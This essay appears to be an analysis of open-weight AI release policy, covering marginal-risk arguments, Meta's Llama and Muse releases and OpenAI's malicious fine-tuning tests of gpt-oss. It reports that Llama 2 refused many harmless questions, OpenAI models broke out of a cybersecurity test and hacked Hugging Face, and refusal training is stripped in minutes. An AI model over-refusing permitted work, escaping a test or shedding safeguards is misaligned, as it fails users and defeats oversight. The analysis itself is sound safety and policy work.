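NTIA acknowledged two weaknesses in the plan. The government didn't have the capacity to monitor many of these risks, and evidence that would justify restricting a model might turn up only after its release, when restrictions can no longer work. The agency also warned against using marginal risk to justify distributing an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems already exist. In January 2025, less than six months after the report came out, President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

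### The case for judging releases by marginal risk

Withholding a model can prevent only the harm that the model would have added. If an equally capable open model is already on thousands of computers, withholding a second one protects almost nobody, and it takes a benefit away from hospitals that can't send patient records to an outside company and researchers who need to look inside a model. Judging by marginal risk also holds open and closed models to the same standard. Closed models fail too, and a government loses more than it gains if it bans an open model for giving information that a closed one gives after a clever prompt.

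The method also requires specific claims. Kapoor and colleagues criticize researchers for often lumping different cyber threats together, when writing malware and finding security flaws need separate analyses. A claim about a named attacker, a named task and the best existing tool is easier to test than the general claim that open models are dangerous.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, written by an adviser to Brazil's Federal District government, also argues that restrictions push people into places where nobody can watch them. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned AI tools. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because chips and chatbots that are sold can leak through a grey market, whereas weights that a developer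 never publishes can get out only if someone steals them or the developer's staff leak them.

### The case for absolute thresholds

An absolute threshold is a level of danger above which nobody should publish weights, whatever else is available. Toh and Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation recently proposed one in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They sort AI systems into three tiers (learning, research and development, and frontier) and would never allow the public to download the weights of frontier systems. Vetted organisations could still use these systems through a hosted service that records who did what.

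Toh and Jain would assign each system a tier based on four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where it is used, and its purpose and safety record. They would apply the highest tier that any one measure indicates. A model of moderate ability that can acquire resources or start copies of other agents would therefore move towards the frontier tier because of its autonomy alone.

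They argue that the developer's loss of control after release hardly matters for a weak model, because even its worst modified version can't do much. The expected harm from being unable to intervene rises with the model's ability, and at some point it exceeds any plausible benefit. Comparing two models on release day doesn't account for this, because better fine-tuning methods can make both of them more dangerous later.

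Also, under a purely marginal test, each developer can point to somebody else's release, so no one is ever responsible for the total risk, which is what people care about for a harm such as an engineered pandemic.

Absolute thresholds also have a serious weakness, because they work only if every capable developer respects them. Toh and Jain want national safety institutes and an international standards body to run the tiers, but a developer in a country that does not take part could publish a frontier model anyway. The rule would then stop careful developers, but not careless ones, from publishing models that add very little risk.

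### How small steps add up

Suppose the capability threshold is a score of 60 on some test of dangerous skill, and the best open model scores 45. Five developers release models one after another, each scoring 3 points more than the last. Each developer publishes only if its new model scores at most 5 points above the best open model.

| Release | Score | Gain over the best open model | Gain over the original 45 |
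|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 51 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 54 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 57 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 60 | 3 | 15 |

All five developers follow the rule honestly, and the fifth release reaches the threshold. The rule never requires any of them to stop, because none of them makes a large jump.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, argued that the model added little to existing open models. It also cautioned that developers should consider absolute risk too, or a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels". Some of the paper's tests had margins of error several points wide. With margins like that, a 3-point gain can be statistically indistinguishable from no gain, so each of the five developers could truthfully report no significant increase.

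One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. If everyone measures from the original 45, the second release is 6 points above it and fails the 5-point rule. This stops the creep, but the baseline soon goes out of date. If a developer ignores the rule and publishes a model that scores 58, a later model scoring 52 would still fail, though it would add nothing to what anyone can already download.

The other reply is an absolute cap that bars anyone from publishing a model that scores 60 or higher. The fifth release would be the first to fail. Like a bounding claim, the cap also has to cover derivatives. If fine-tuning within a plausible budget adds 6 points, modifiers can already bring the third release to 60, so the second is the last safe release.

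A developer could use a cap to decide which models it must never publish, and marginal risk to decide how much caution the others need. The two conflict when a model reaches the cap after someone else has published an equivalent one, because a strict cap forbids the release and a marginal test allows it. Forbidding it probably makes sense if the existing model is new and few people have it, since hosts could still take it down and limit casual use. It makes much less sense once copies are widespread.

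### What to compare a new model with

The 15-point rise in the example depends on comparing open models with other open models. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that scores 60 on a test where a person with only web search scores 20, the best open model scores 45, and the best closed model scores 70. The marginal risk is 40 points measured against web search, 15 against the best open model, and −10 against the best closed model, so a developer who chooses the baseline can largely determine the result.

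Web search was the natural baseline when models mostly repeated public information, and NTIA used it in its finding on weapons. That baseline is now too low for a release decision because people who can search the web can also download a capable model, so using it overstates the marginal risk of every release.

Closed models are too high a baseline unless the analyst allows for their safeguards. A closed model with a score of 70 might give a determined attacker only 50 points' worth of help, because filters block some requests and the company bans accounts. Kapoor and colleagues add that analysts should check these safeguards rather than assume they work. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that didn't refuse, to represent the help available to an attacker who gets past every safeguard. Few real attackers manage that, so the comparison made the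 added risk from gpt-oss look smaller. They also compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

The best baseline is probably whatever a given attacker can get, taking into account any safeguards on it. An amateur can usually get the best open model plus web search. A well-funded state may have its own model, in which case an open release adds very little.

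Timing matters as well as scores, because open models tend to match closed ones after a delay. NTIA's chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* collects 2024 estimates of this lag. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which had an interest in showing that open models were catching up, counted about 28 months between OpenAI's GPT-2 and an open equivalent, but about eight between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

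The lag has since shrunk. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* (The Decoder, 2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute study that found that open-weight models were a few months behind on cybersecurity. Both figures depend on the tests used, and a model can do well on a public benchmark without doing as well on real tasks.

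If open models nearly always trail closed ones, nearly every open release passes a test that uses the best closed model as its baseline, which makes the test useless. A short lag also leaves governments little time to act. NTIA called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it the "policymaking runway", and advised officials to measure it because restrictions work best before the open model appears. NTIA's own report took nine months from the executive order to publication. If a government began a similar study only after a closed model showed a dangerous ability, open models would catch up before the study was finished.

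### The argument in 2026

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies, led by Nvidia and Microsoft according to Fortune (2026), published an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and they came to include Google and OpenAI, which keep their most capable models closed.

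The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argued that prohibition was the wrong response. They wrote that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They also wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" instead of an assumption that closed systems are safer.

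This is the marginal-risk argument with closed models as the baseline, but without the analysis that Kapoor and colleagues asked for. The letter contains no specific threat, no measurement of added risk and no level of ability at which the signatories would change their minds. These omissions are understandable in a short public letter, but they matter because a government that waits for demonstrated harm from a published model will act when the model can no longer be recalled. On modified versions, the signatories argued that many outside researchers would find and fix faults, but that doesn't help when the person modifying the model wants the fault.

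Their point about defenders has better support. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test that same month and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to use a commercial closed model in their response, but its safeguards blocked them, so they turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. This is only one incident, but it shows that a closed model's safeguards can hinder defenders.

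Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, did not sign, and its chief executive explained why on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". That condition is absolute because it concerns what a model can do, not how it compares with other models. But he used a marginal argument against the proposed ban, writing that people who want to attack others with a Chinese model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so forbidding those businesses to use it would do little for security.

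Amodei agreed with the signatories that open models increase access and competition, but disagreed that they make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while building defences would take years even in the best case. This example fits Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step, ease of defence. It suggests that the balance between attackers and defenders can differ between biology and cybersecurity, where a model that finds a flaw can also help fix it.

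Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and many other signatories build products on them. The Decoder reported that critics accused Anthropic of disparaging open models to protect its business from cheaper competition. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show which arguments are wrong.

Instead of a ban, Amodei proposed tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation of closed models, and mandatory safety tests before release. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*, the tests would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend). He acknowledged that the tests would need support from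 other countries, including China, to be truly effective. Identical tests would not treat open and closed models equally in practice, because testers would also have to test modified versions of an open model.

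## Meta's releases, from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Since Meta began its Llama series of language models in 2023, its reasons for calling the release of their weights safe have changed several times. It first relied on choosing who got the weights, then on training the model to refuse harmful requests, and then on studies finding that the model added little to what people could already do with the internet. In April 2026, Meta judged that its newest model would be high risk without safeguards and kept the weights private. Six months later, it published the weights of a later version.

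### LLaMA: choosing the users

Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. The models had no refusal training and continued whatever text they received, so any safety argument depended on the people who had them.

About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but told The Verge that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Modified versions appeared within weeks, including one that Stanford researchers trained on answers from an OpenAI model.

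In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complaining that Meta seemed to have done little to stop LLaMA from helping with dangerous or criminal tasks. As an example, they wrote that LLaMA had produced a note in which somebody's son asks for money to get out of trouble, a request ChatGPT had refused. They also asked how Meta had assessed the risks before the release. Vox's *Why Meta's move to make its new AI open source* quotes a similar complaint Blumenthal made on Twitter about "a real risk of fraud, privacy intrusions & cybercrime".

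The example was weak because a fraudster can write such a note without help, but the question about risk assessment was fair. Meta's paper on LLaMA measured bias, toxic language and false statements. It did not examine what criminals could do with the model.

### Llama 2: refusal training and a use policy

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to nearly anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses. Zuckerberg argued that openness improves safety because more people can examine the software and fix its problems. Unlike the first LLaMA, Llama 2 came with a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests and an acceptable use policy that banned uses such as weapons development, fraud and military work.

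Meta had more than 350 people try to get harmful answers out of the chat models, then trained the models on what they found. For one 7-billion-weight model, Meta reported that the number of successful attacks each tester could write in an hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Vox's writer thought Meta had overdone the safety training, because the model refused many harmless questions that contained an alarming word. She also noted that the tests covered harmful or racist answers, not the larger risks that people worry about with advanced AI.

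All of this evidence was about how Meta's unmodified chat model responded to prompts. Meta also published the base versions of Llama 2, which had no refusal training, so a modifier who wanted a model that didn't refuse could start from one of those without having to remove any safeguards.

Outside scrutiny found a problem, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Meta couldn't fix it in the copies people already had. In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported the under-$200 attack on the 70-billion-weight chat model mentioned earlier. They fine-tuned the model on a single graphics card until it refused under 1% of the harmful requests in two test sets, and it kept its general abilities.

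### Llama 3 and 3.1: measuring how much the model helps

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights, that July. By then it had better evidence about misuse, including two uplift studies, which compare how well people do a harmful task with and without a model's help. Meta describes both in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and gives more detail on the first in *CyberSecEval 3* (2024).

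The first study tested whether the 405-billion-weight model helped people hack. The participants were 62 Meta employees who volunteered. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half were technical staff without that experience. Each participant first attempted a simulated attack with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and the model. Novices completed about 22% more phases of the attack with the model and experts about 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

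Everyone did the unaided attack first, so practice could have made the model look more helpful than it was, which makes the small measured effect more reassuring. But with 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a 22% improvement for novices would matter if it were real.

The second study tested whether Llama 3 helped people plan a chemical or biological attack. The participants had either no training in the subject or a moderate amount, and worked in teams of two. Meta gave each team six hours to write a fictional plan for acquiring, producing, weaponising and delivering an agent. Some teams had only the internet, while the others also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. Specialists scored the plans on criteria including scientific accuracy, detail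 and chance of success.

Teams with the model didn't score significantly better, either overall or when the results were separated by model size (70 or 405 billion weights) or by type of scenario (chemical or biological). Meta reported that it had calculated the sample size it needed, but the paper doesn't give the number of teams. The study measured written plans, so it couldn't show whether the model would help someone whose laboratory experiment had failed.

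Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks. A conclusion about a release also covers the model's derivatives, but neither study, as Meta describes it, tested a model altered for harm. Participants used Llama 3 as a helpful assistant with good tools, not a copy with its refusals removed or one with extra training in biology. In terms of the bounding claim, Meta estimated c(W), the danger of the released model, but not the danger of the rest of D(W, B). A fair test of the claim would have included a third group using the most harmful version Meta's engineers could make.

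Zuckerberg made a broader argument in an open letter that accompanied Llama 3.1. He wrote that the starting point was whether a model could do more harm than information people can quickly find with Google. This marginal-risk argument used web search as its baseline, and the uplift studies were designed to test it. He also argued that if everybody has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to stop smaller bad actors. That may work for spam or scams, but it's less convincing for a biological attack, where defenders with more computing power can still respond too late.

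Meta also offered filter models that deployers could run alongside Llama. The main one, Llama Guard 3, is an 8-billion-weight model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. In Meta's own tests, it cut rule-breaking answers by about 65% on average but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. A company building a homework app would have good reason to install it, but a criminal would not.

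### How Meta answered its critics

Removing refusals became easier with each generation. In July 2024, Volkov of Palisade Research reported in *Badllama 3* that he had stripped the safety training from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in one minute and from the 70-billion-weight version in 30 minutes, each on one graphics card. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes a Financial Times test in which journalists removed the refusals from Llama 3.3, a later model, in less than ten minutes with a free tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered a question about the lethal dose of ricin, which the original had refused to discuss.

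Meta's replies were mostly about what users were supposed to do. When Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese military researchers had built on Llama, a Meta policy director answered that such use was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A few days later Meta announced that the US military could use its models. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* called both statements meaningless, since Meta could neither grant nor withhold access to weights that anyone could download. That goes slightly too far, because a licence does matter to an American defence contractor, which Meta could sue, though it doesn't matter to the Chinese army.

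Transformer also highlighted a sentence in Meta's cybersecurity research, which had found that Llama 3 complied with up to 26% of clearly malicious prompts on some tests. The researchers wrote that they expected "guardrails will be added as a best practice in all deployments". Meta could not check whether this happened, and thousands of uncensored variants were already available.

The incidents of misuse that Transformer collected were real but fairly ordinary. Researchers at Indiana University found criminal hacking tools built on uncensored Llama 2, the security company CrowdStrike suspected that someone had used Llama 2 in an attack on a financial firm, and a ransomware criminal reported using Llama to sort through stolen data. Meta's best defence in these years was that its models weren't capable enough to do much damage, which would hold only while the models stayed weak, and Meta was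 spending billions of dollars to make them stronger.

### Muse Spark: the first closed model

Meta published its first formal policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025. It described catastrophic scenarios, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and set risk levels by how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. The word "uniquely" made this a test of marginal risk, because a model that adds nothing to existing tools doesn't uniquely enable anything.

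Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to wide criticism of its quality. Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang to run a new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI* reported.

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and it was the first Meta language model without public weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that Muse Spark scored 52 on the company Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, compared with 18 for the larger of the two Llama 4 models. The Decoder also pointed out that Meta had to start earning back its enormous spending on AI, so safety wasn't the only reason to keep the model closed.

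On the same day, Meta replaced its policy with a longer one, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta promised that its standards would apply to all frontier models, "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed" (an API lets customers' software send requests to a hosted model). The company also acknowledged that no evaluation is exhaustive and said it therefore monitored live traffic for unexpected problems. Meta can't monitor live traffic to an open-weight model, so one of the main parts of the policy doesn't apply to it.

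Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* explains how the company applied the framework. Meta tested the model for chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of human control. It couldn't rule out that a public release would contribute materially to the framework's catastrophic chemical and biological scenarios, so it rated the model "high risk" in that area before safeguards. The framework permits release only if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower". Meta added refusals on dangerous subjects, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of suspicious users over long periods. It then judged the risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, its own assistant.

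The second and third safeguards exist only on Meta's servers, and the refusal scores also partly depended on those servers. Meta reported that Muse Spark refused 98.0% of requests on one biology test and 99.4% on a test about chemical agents, the highest among the models it compared, but it tested the deployed system, not the bare model. When Meta introduced Muse Spark, it credited the refusals to filtered training data, safety training and "system-level guardrails". A downloaded copy would have the first two but not the guardrails.

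Refusals were also less reliable when an attacker persisted over several turns. In a broader test of prohibited requests, an AI attacker that adapted its questions as it went succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. Meta can ban a user who does this on its own service.

Another result in the report bears on open weights, though Meta didn't present it that way. Meta tested Muse Spark on the bottlenecks that normally stop would-be attackers and compared it with three models identified only as open-source models A, B and C.

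| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A scored about as well as Muse Spark, apart from the chemical test. So Meta had some evidence in April that publishing Muse Spark would add little to what people could already download, at least for biological weapons, but it still kept the model closed. Two months later, Wang said at a conference that Meta has many ways to reduce such risks when it launches a model in a product, but that "It's much harder to do that when you open-source the model" (quoted in Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'*, 2026).

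In July Meta began selling access to an updated version through an API, which let outside developers connect the model to their own tools. It assessed the same catastrophic risks again in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. This was sensible, since some of the April conclusions had assumed that attackers couldn't connect the model to outside tools. Publishing weights changes the context much more than adding an API does.

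### Muse Glimmer: small enough to be safe

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that runs on a good home computer, and promised to publish the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words at the same time, contrasting Meta's approach with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

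Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, a model it had rated high risk without safeguards, so Glimmer may have inherited dangerous knowledge. The model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces alongside compressed copies of the model, gives Glimmer's scores on six tests of relevant knowledge. The table compares them with Muse Spark's April scores and with those of Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

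| Test (% correct) | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4 | 41.5 | 58.9 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7 | 52.3 | 59.6 |
| Virology (VCT) | 49.7 | 37.0 | 48.0 |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 88.4 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP) | 85.6 | 75.2 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 80.2 | 81.9 |

Glimmer scored below its teacher on every test, sometimes only slightly. Meta argued that Glimmer was roughly level with other open models of its size and weaker than larger open ones, so it was "unlikely to materially enable new threats". This is again a marginal-risk argument, but with open models as the baseline instead of web search. It is reasonable for a model this size, because someone who wants help with a pathogen and can run Kimi K3 has no reason to use Glimmer.

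The rest of the assessment was less thorough. Meta wrote that Glimmer fell outside the framework's definition of frontier AI because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark, and that it had assessed Glimmer as a precaution. It tested Glimmer for chemical and biological risks, including on the bottleneck tests, and rated those risks moderate or lower. It inferred the same rating for cyberattacks and loss of control, without separate tests, because the more capable Muse Spark had received that rating.

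This inference has a gap because Muse Spark had protections that Glimmer lacks. Meta based Muse Spark's cyber rating mainly on the model's limited hacking ability, but it also counted the model's refusals and its own monitoring of misuse as extra protection. Glimmer's users can remove the refusals, and nobody monitors them. The conclusion may still be right, because Muse Spark solved only 65.4% of the challenges on a standard hacking benchmark, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. But a claim about the stronger hosted model doesn't show how well a smaller one would do after a skilled team had fine-tuned it for hacking.

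Meta expected people to alter Glimmer. It published the full-precision weights "for fine-tuning and research" under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, along with two compressed versions at about 4 bits per weight. Meta found that compression reduced accuracy by 0.2% and 1.0% on 15 benchmarks. The card gives no figure for how compression affected safety behaviour and describes no test of a copy deliberately altered for harm. It also doesn't specify whether the copy used in the biology tests had already gone through refusal training, which could have lowered its scores. Meta recommended that deployers add guardrails and do their own safety testing, much as it had with Llama.

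### Muse Spark Open

Meta published the larger model on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion weights, of which about 42 billion are active for each token, and Wang called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. Three days earlier, Meta had announced Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it kept closed. According to TechCentral.ie, Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

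Meta made three public claims about the safety of the open model. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) quotes Meta as saying it had built in "strong safeguards". Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta also said it had given the model extra safety training, because people can modify and deploy open-weight models on their own, and that the model had passed release criteria derived from Meta's framework. By then Meta had renamed the framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

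Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), an Arabic news article that relays a report by SiliconANGLE, describes the extra training as suited to use outside the controls on Meta's own services. On that description, Meta taught the model to refuse more reliably on its own, to make up for the missing filters. This would help an honest company that runs the model unchanged. It would help against modification only if the training also made refusals harder to remove, and neither article reports a measurement of that.

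The model's size gives some protection, at least for a while. Fine-tuning its 816 billion weights takes far more equipment than fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Llama, so fewer people can do it. But a single well-equipped group could publish an altered copy, and several cloud companies already offer to run the original.

Compressing the model could also weaken any protection gained from the extra safety training. Meta advertised that two Apple Mac Studio computers with a combined terabyte of memory could run the model. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up about 1,630 gigabytes, so anyone using this setup must store it at 8 bits or fewer. Meta's launch claims, as the press reported them, don't mention testing whether the effects of the safety training survive compression.

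### What changed between April and October

The reasoning in the April report, applied to an open-weight release, favors keeping the model closed. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and its policy requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. Of the three safeguards it used, two stop working when someone downloads the weights, and outsiders had removed the third from Llama 2 and Llama 3 for very little money. Meta never published a rating for an open version of the April model, but a rating below high would be hard to justify on this evidence.

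By October a later version had passed. Meta could have reached that result in three ways, and each would need different evidence.

Muse Spark Open might know less about weapons than the April model did, for example because Meta removed more hazardous material from its training data. But the April model was also trained on filtered data, and Meta still couldn't rule out high risk. To support this explanation, Meta would need to publish the open model's scores with its refusals switched off.

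Meta might instead have counted the extra safety training as the safeguard that reduced the risk. The case for release would then depend on the model's refusals holding, so the evidence would have to come from people attacking the weights to break those refusals. OpenAI had published tests of a deliberately harmful version of gpt-oss more than a year earlier, so Meta had a method to copy.

The remaining possibility is that Meta compared the model with what was already public, as it had with Glimmer. This is the most plausible justification, because Kimi K3 beat the April version of Muse Spark on three of the six knowledge tests and came close on two others. But Meta's April tests already included a comparable open model, and Meta decided against release then, so either its standard for comparison had changed or safety hadn't been the deciding reason in April.

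The same question will come up with Muse Wonder. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta couldn't rule out that the model would reach the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. Meta reached the same finding for Muse Spark in April. With safeguards in place, it rated Muse Wonder's remaining risk moderate or lower. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) promised a full report with additional safety evaluations. If Meta opens its second-best model each time it builds a better one, and judges each release only against models that are already public, its releases could add up like those of the five developers in the earlier example.

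## OpenAI's gpt-oss: fine-tuning the model for harm before releasing it

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. This was a change of course for OpenAI, which kept its main models closed. In January, after the success of DeepSeek's open models, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company had been "on the wrong side of history", according to Fortune (2025).

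Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning (MFT) to train a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible, and it published the results. Meta's reports on Llama and Muse Glimmer don't describe a test like this. Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who did the work, pointed out that developers had usually estimated the harm from an open-weight model by reporting how often it refused unsafe requests, which covers only the version they release.

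### The argument as a safety case

OpenAI made a bounding claim that an attacker with a stated budget can't fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The threshold comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also made a claim about marginal risk, that publishing the weights would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models.

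OpenAI had published no score that marks the High level, so it used its closed model o3 as a measuring stick. It had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas. If W′ is the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI managed to make, c is dangerous capability and T is the threshold, the reasoning is:

c(W′) ≤ c(o3) < T

The MFT experiments support the left-hand inequality. The right-hand one depends on OpenAI's own judgement of o3. The argument also needs an inductive step, because W′ is only the worst version OpenAI found, and outsiders might produce a more harmful one.

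OpenAI didn't fine-tune for the framework's remaining area, AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the model wasn't close to the High threshold in that area and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this. They worked only on the 120b model, because it was the more capable of the two.

### The assumed attacker

The attacker in OpenAI's scenario has strong technical skills, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

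This budget is close to the highest that makes sense. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If an hour costs $2 to rent, that is $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum, and one million dollars would buy about a quarter of the run. So the assumed attacker may not be much poorer than a developer, at least in computing, but lacks the skill, the data and the experience of earlier failed runs. A budget ten times larger could probably buy those too, and the bounding claim would then establish very little.

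OpenAI's High capability level in biology concerns novices. No novice could do this fine-tuning, so the test fits a scenario in which a skilled team alters the model and novices download the result.

OpenAI left estimates of the fine-tuning's cost for later work, so readers know the imagined attacker's budget but not how much of it the test used.

### Two kinds of training

OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The team ran the training on the system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, a system few attackers could match.

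OpenAI began with anti-refusal training, which rewarded the model for answering requests it had learned to decline. After mild adjustment of the training settings, refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. This result weakens the case for refusal training as a safeguard, but OpenAI didn't rely on it. The company instead made an inability case, which argues that a model isn't capable enough to cause the harm in question.

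The team then trained the model in each dangerous field. For biology, they gave it specialist material and improved its web searching, because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing raises scores on biology tests. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team created extra training data for that skill.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. The company held back a professional-level set for the final test. It published only an outline of these methods and did not release the altered weights.

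### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues used four in-house tests. The table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and human experts.

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three | Above the 20% baseline |
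| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that people rarely write down | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus (80%) |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Significantly higher than all three | Below a strong expert (36.4%) |

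Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. Having several copies of the model vote on an answer added nothing. This suggests that a richer attacker running the same sort of training wouldn't do much better, which supports OpenAI's case. It also suggests that someone with much less than a million dollars could get most of the improvement, since removing refusals is cheap and connecting a model to a search engine isn't hard.

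The TroubleshootingBench result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim about marginal risk. For this benchmark, scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used, changed any that came from publications, and then introduced mistakes for the model to find. The answers weren't online, so a model couldn't have memorised them. Even without malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss beat the three open models by a statistically significant margin. Someone without laboratory experience is also likely to need help working out why an experiment failed.

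SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio didn't test Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out after its analysis. Its wider assessment also included longer tasks and manual attempts to draw out dangerous help. OpenAI's summary of that assessment in the model card was slightly more reassuring, reporting that the fine-tuned model remained below o3 in reliability and depth.

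### The filter on the training data

OpenAI had also tried to keep hazardous biology knowledge out of the model. It reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove harmful material from the training text and cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

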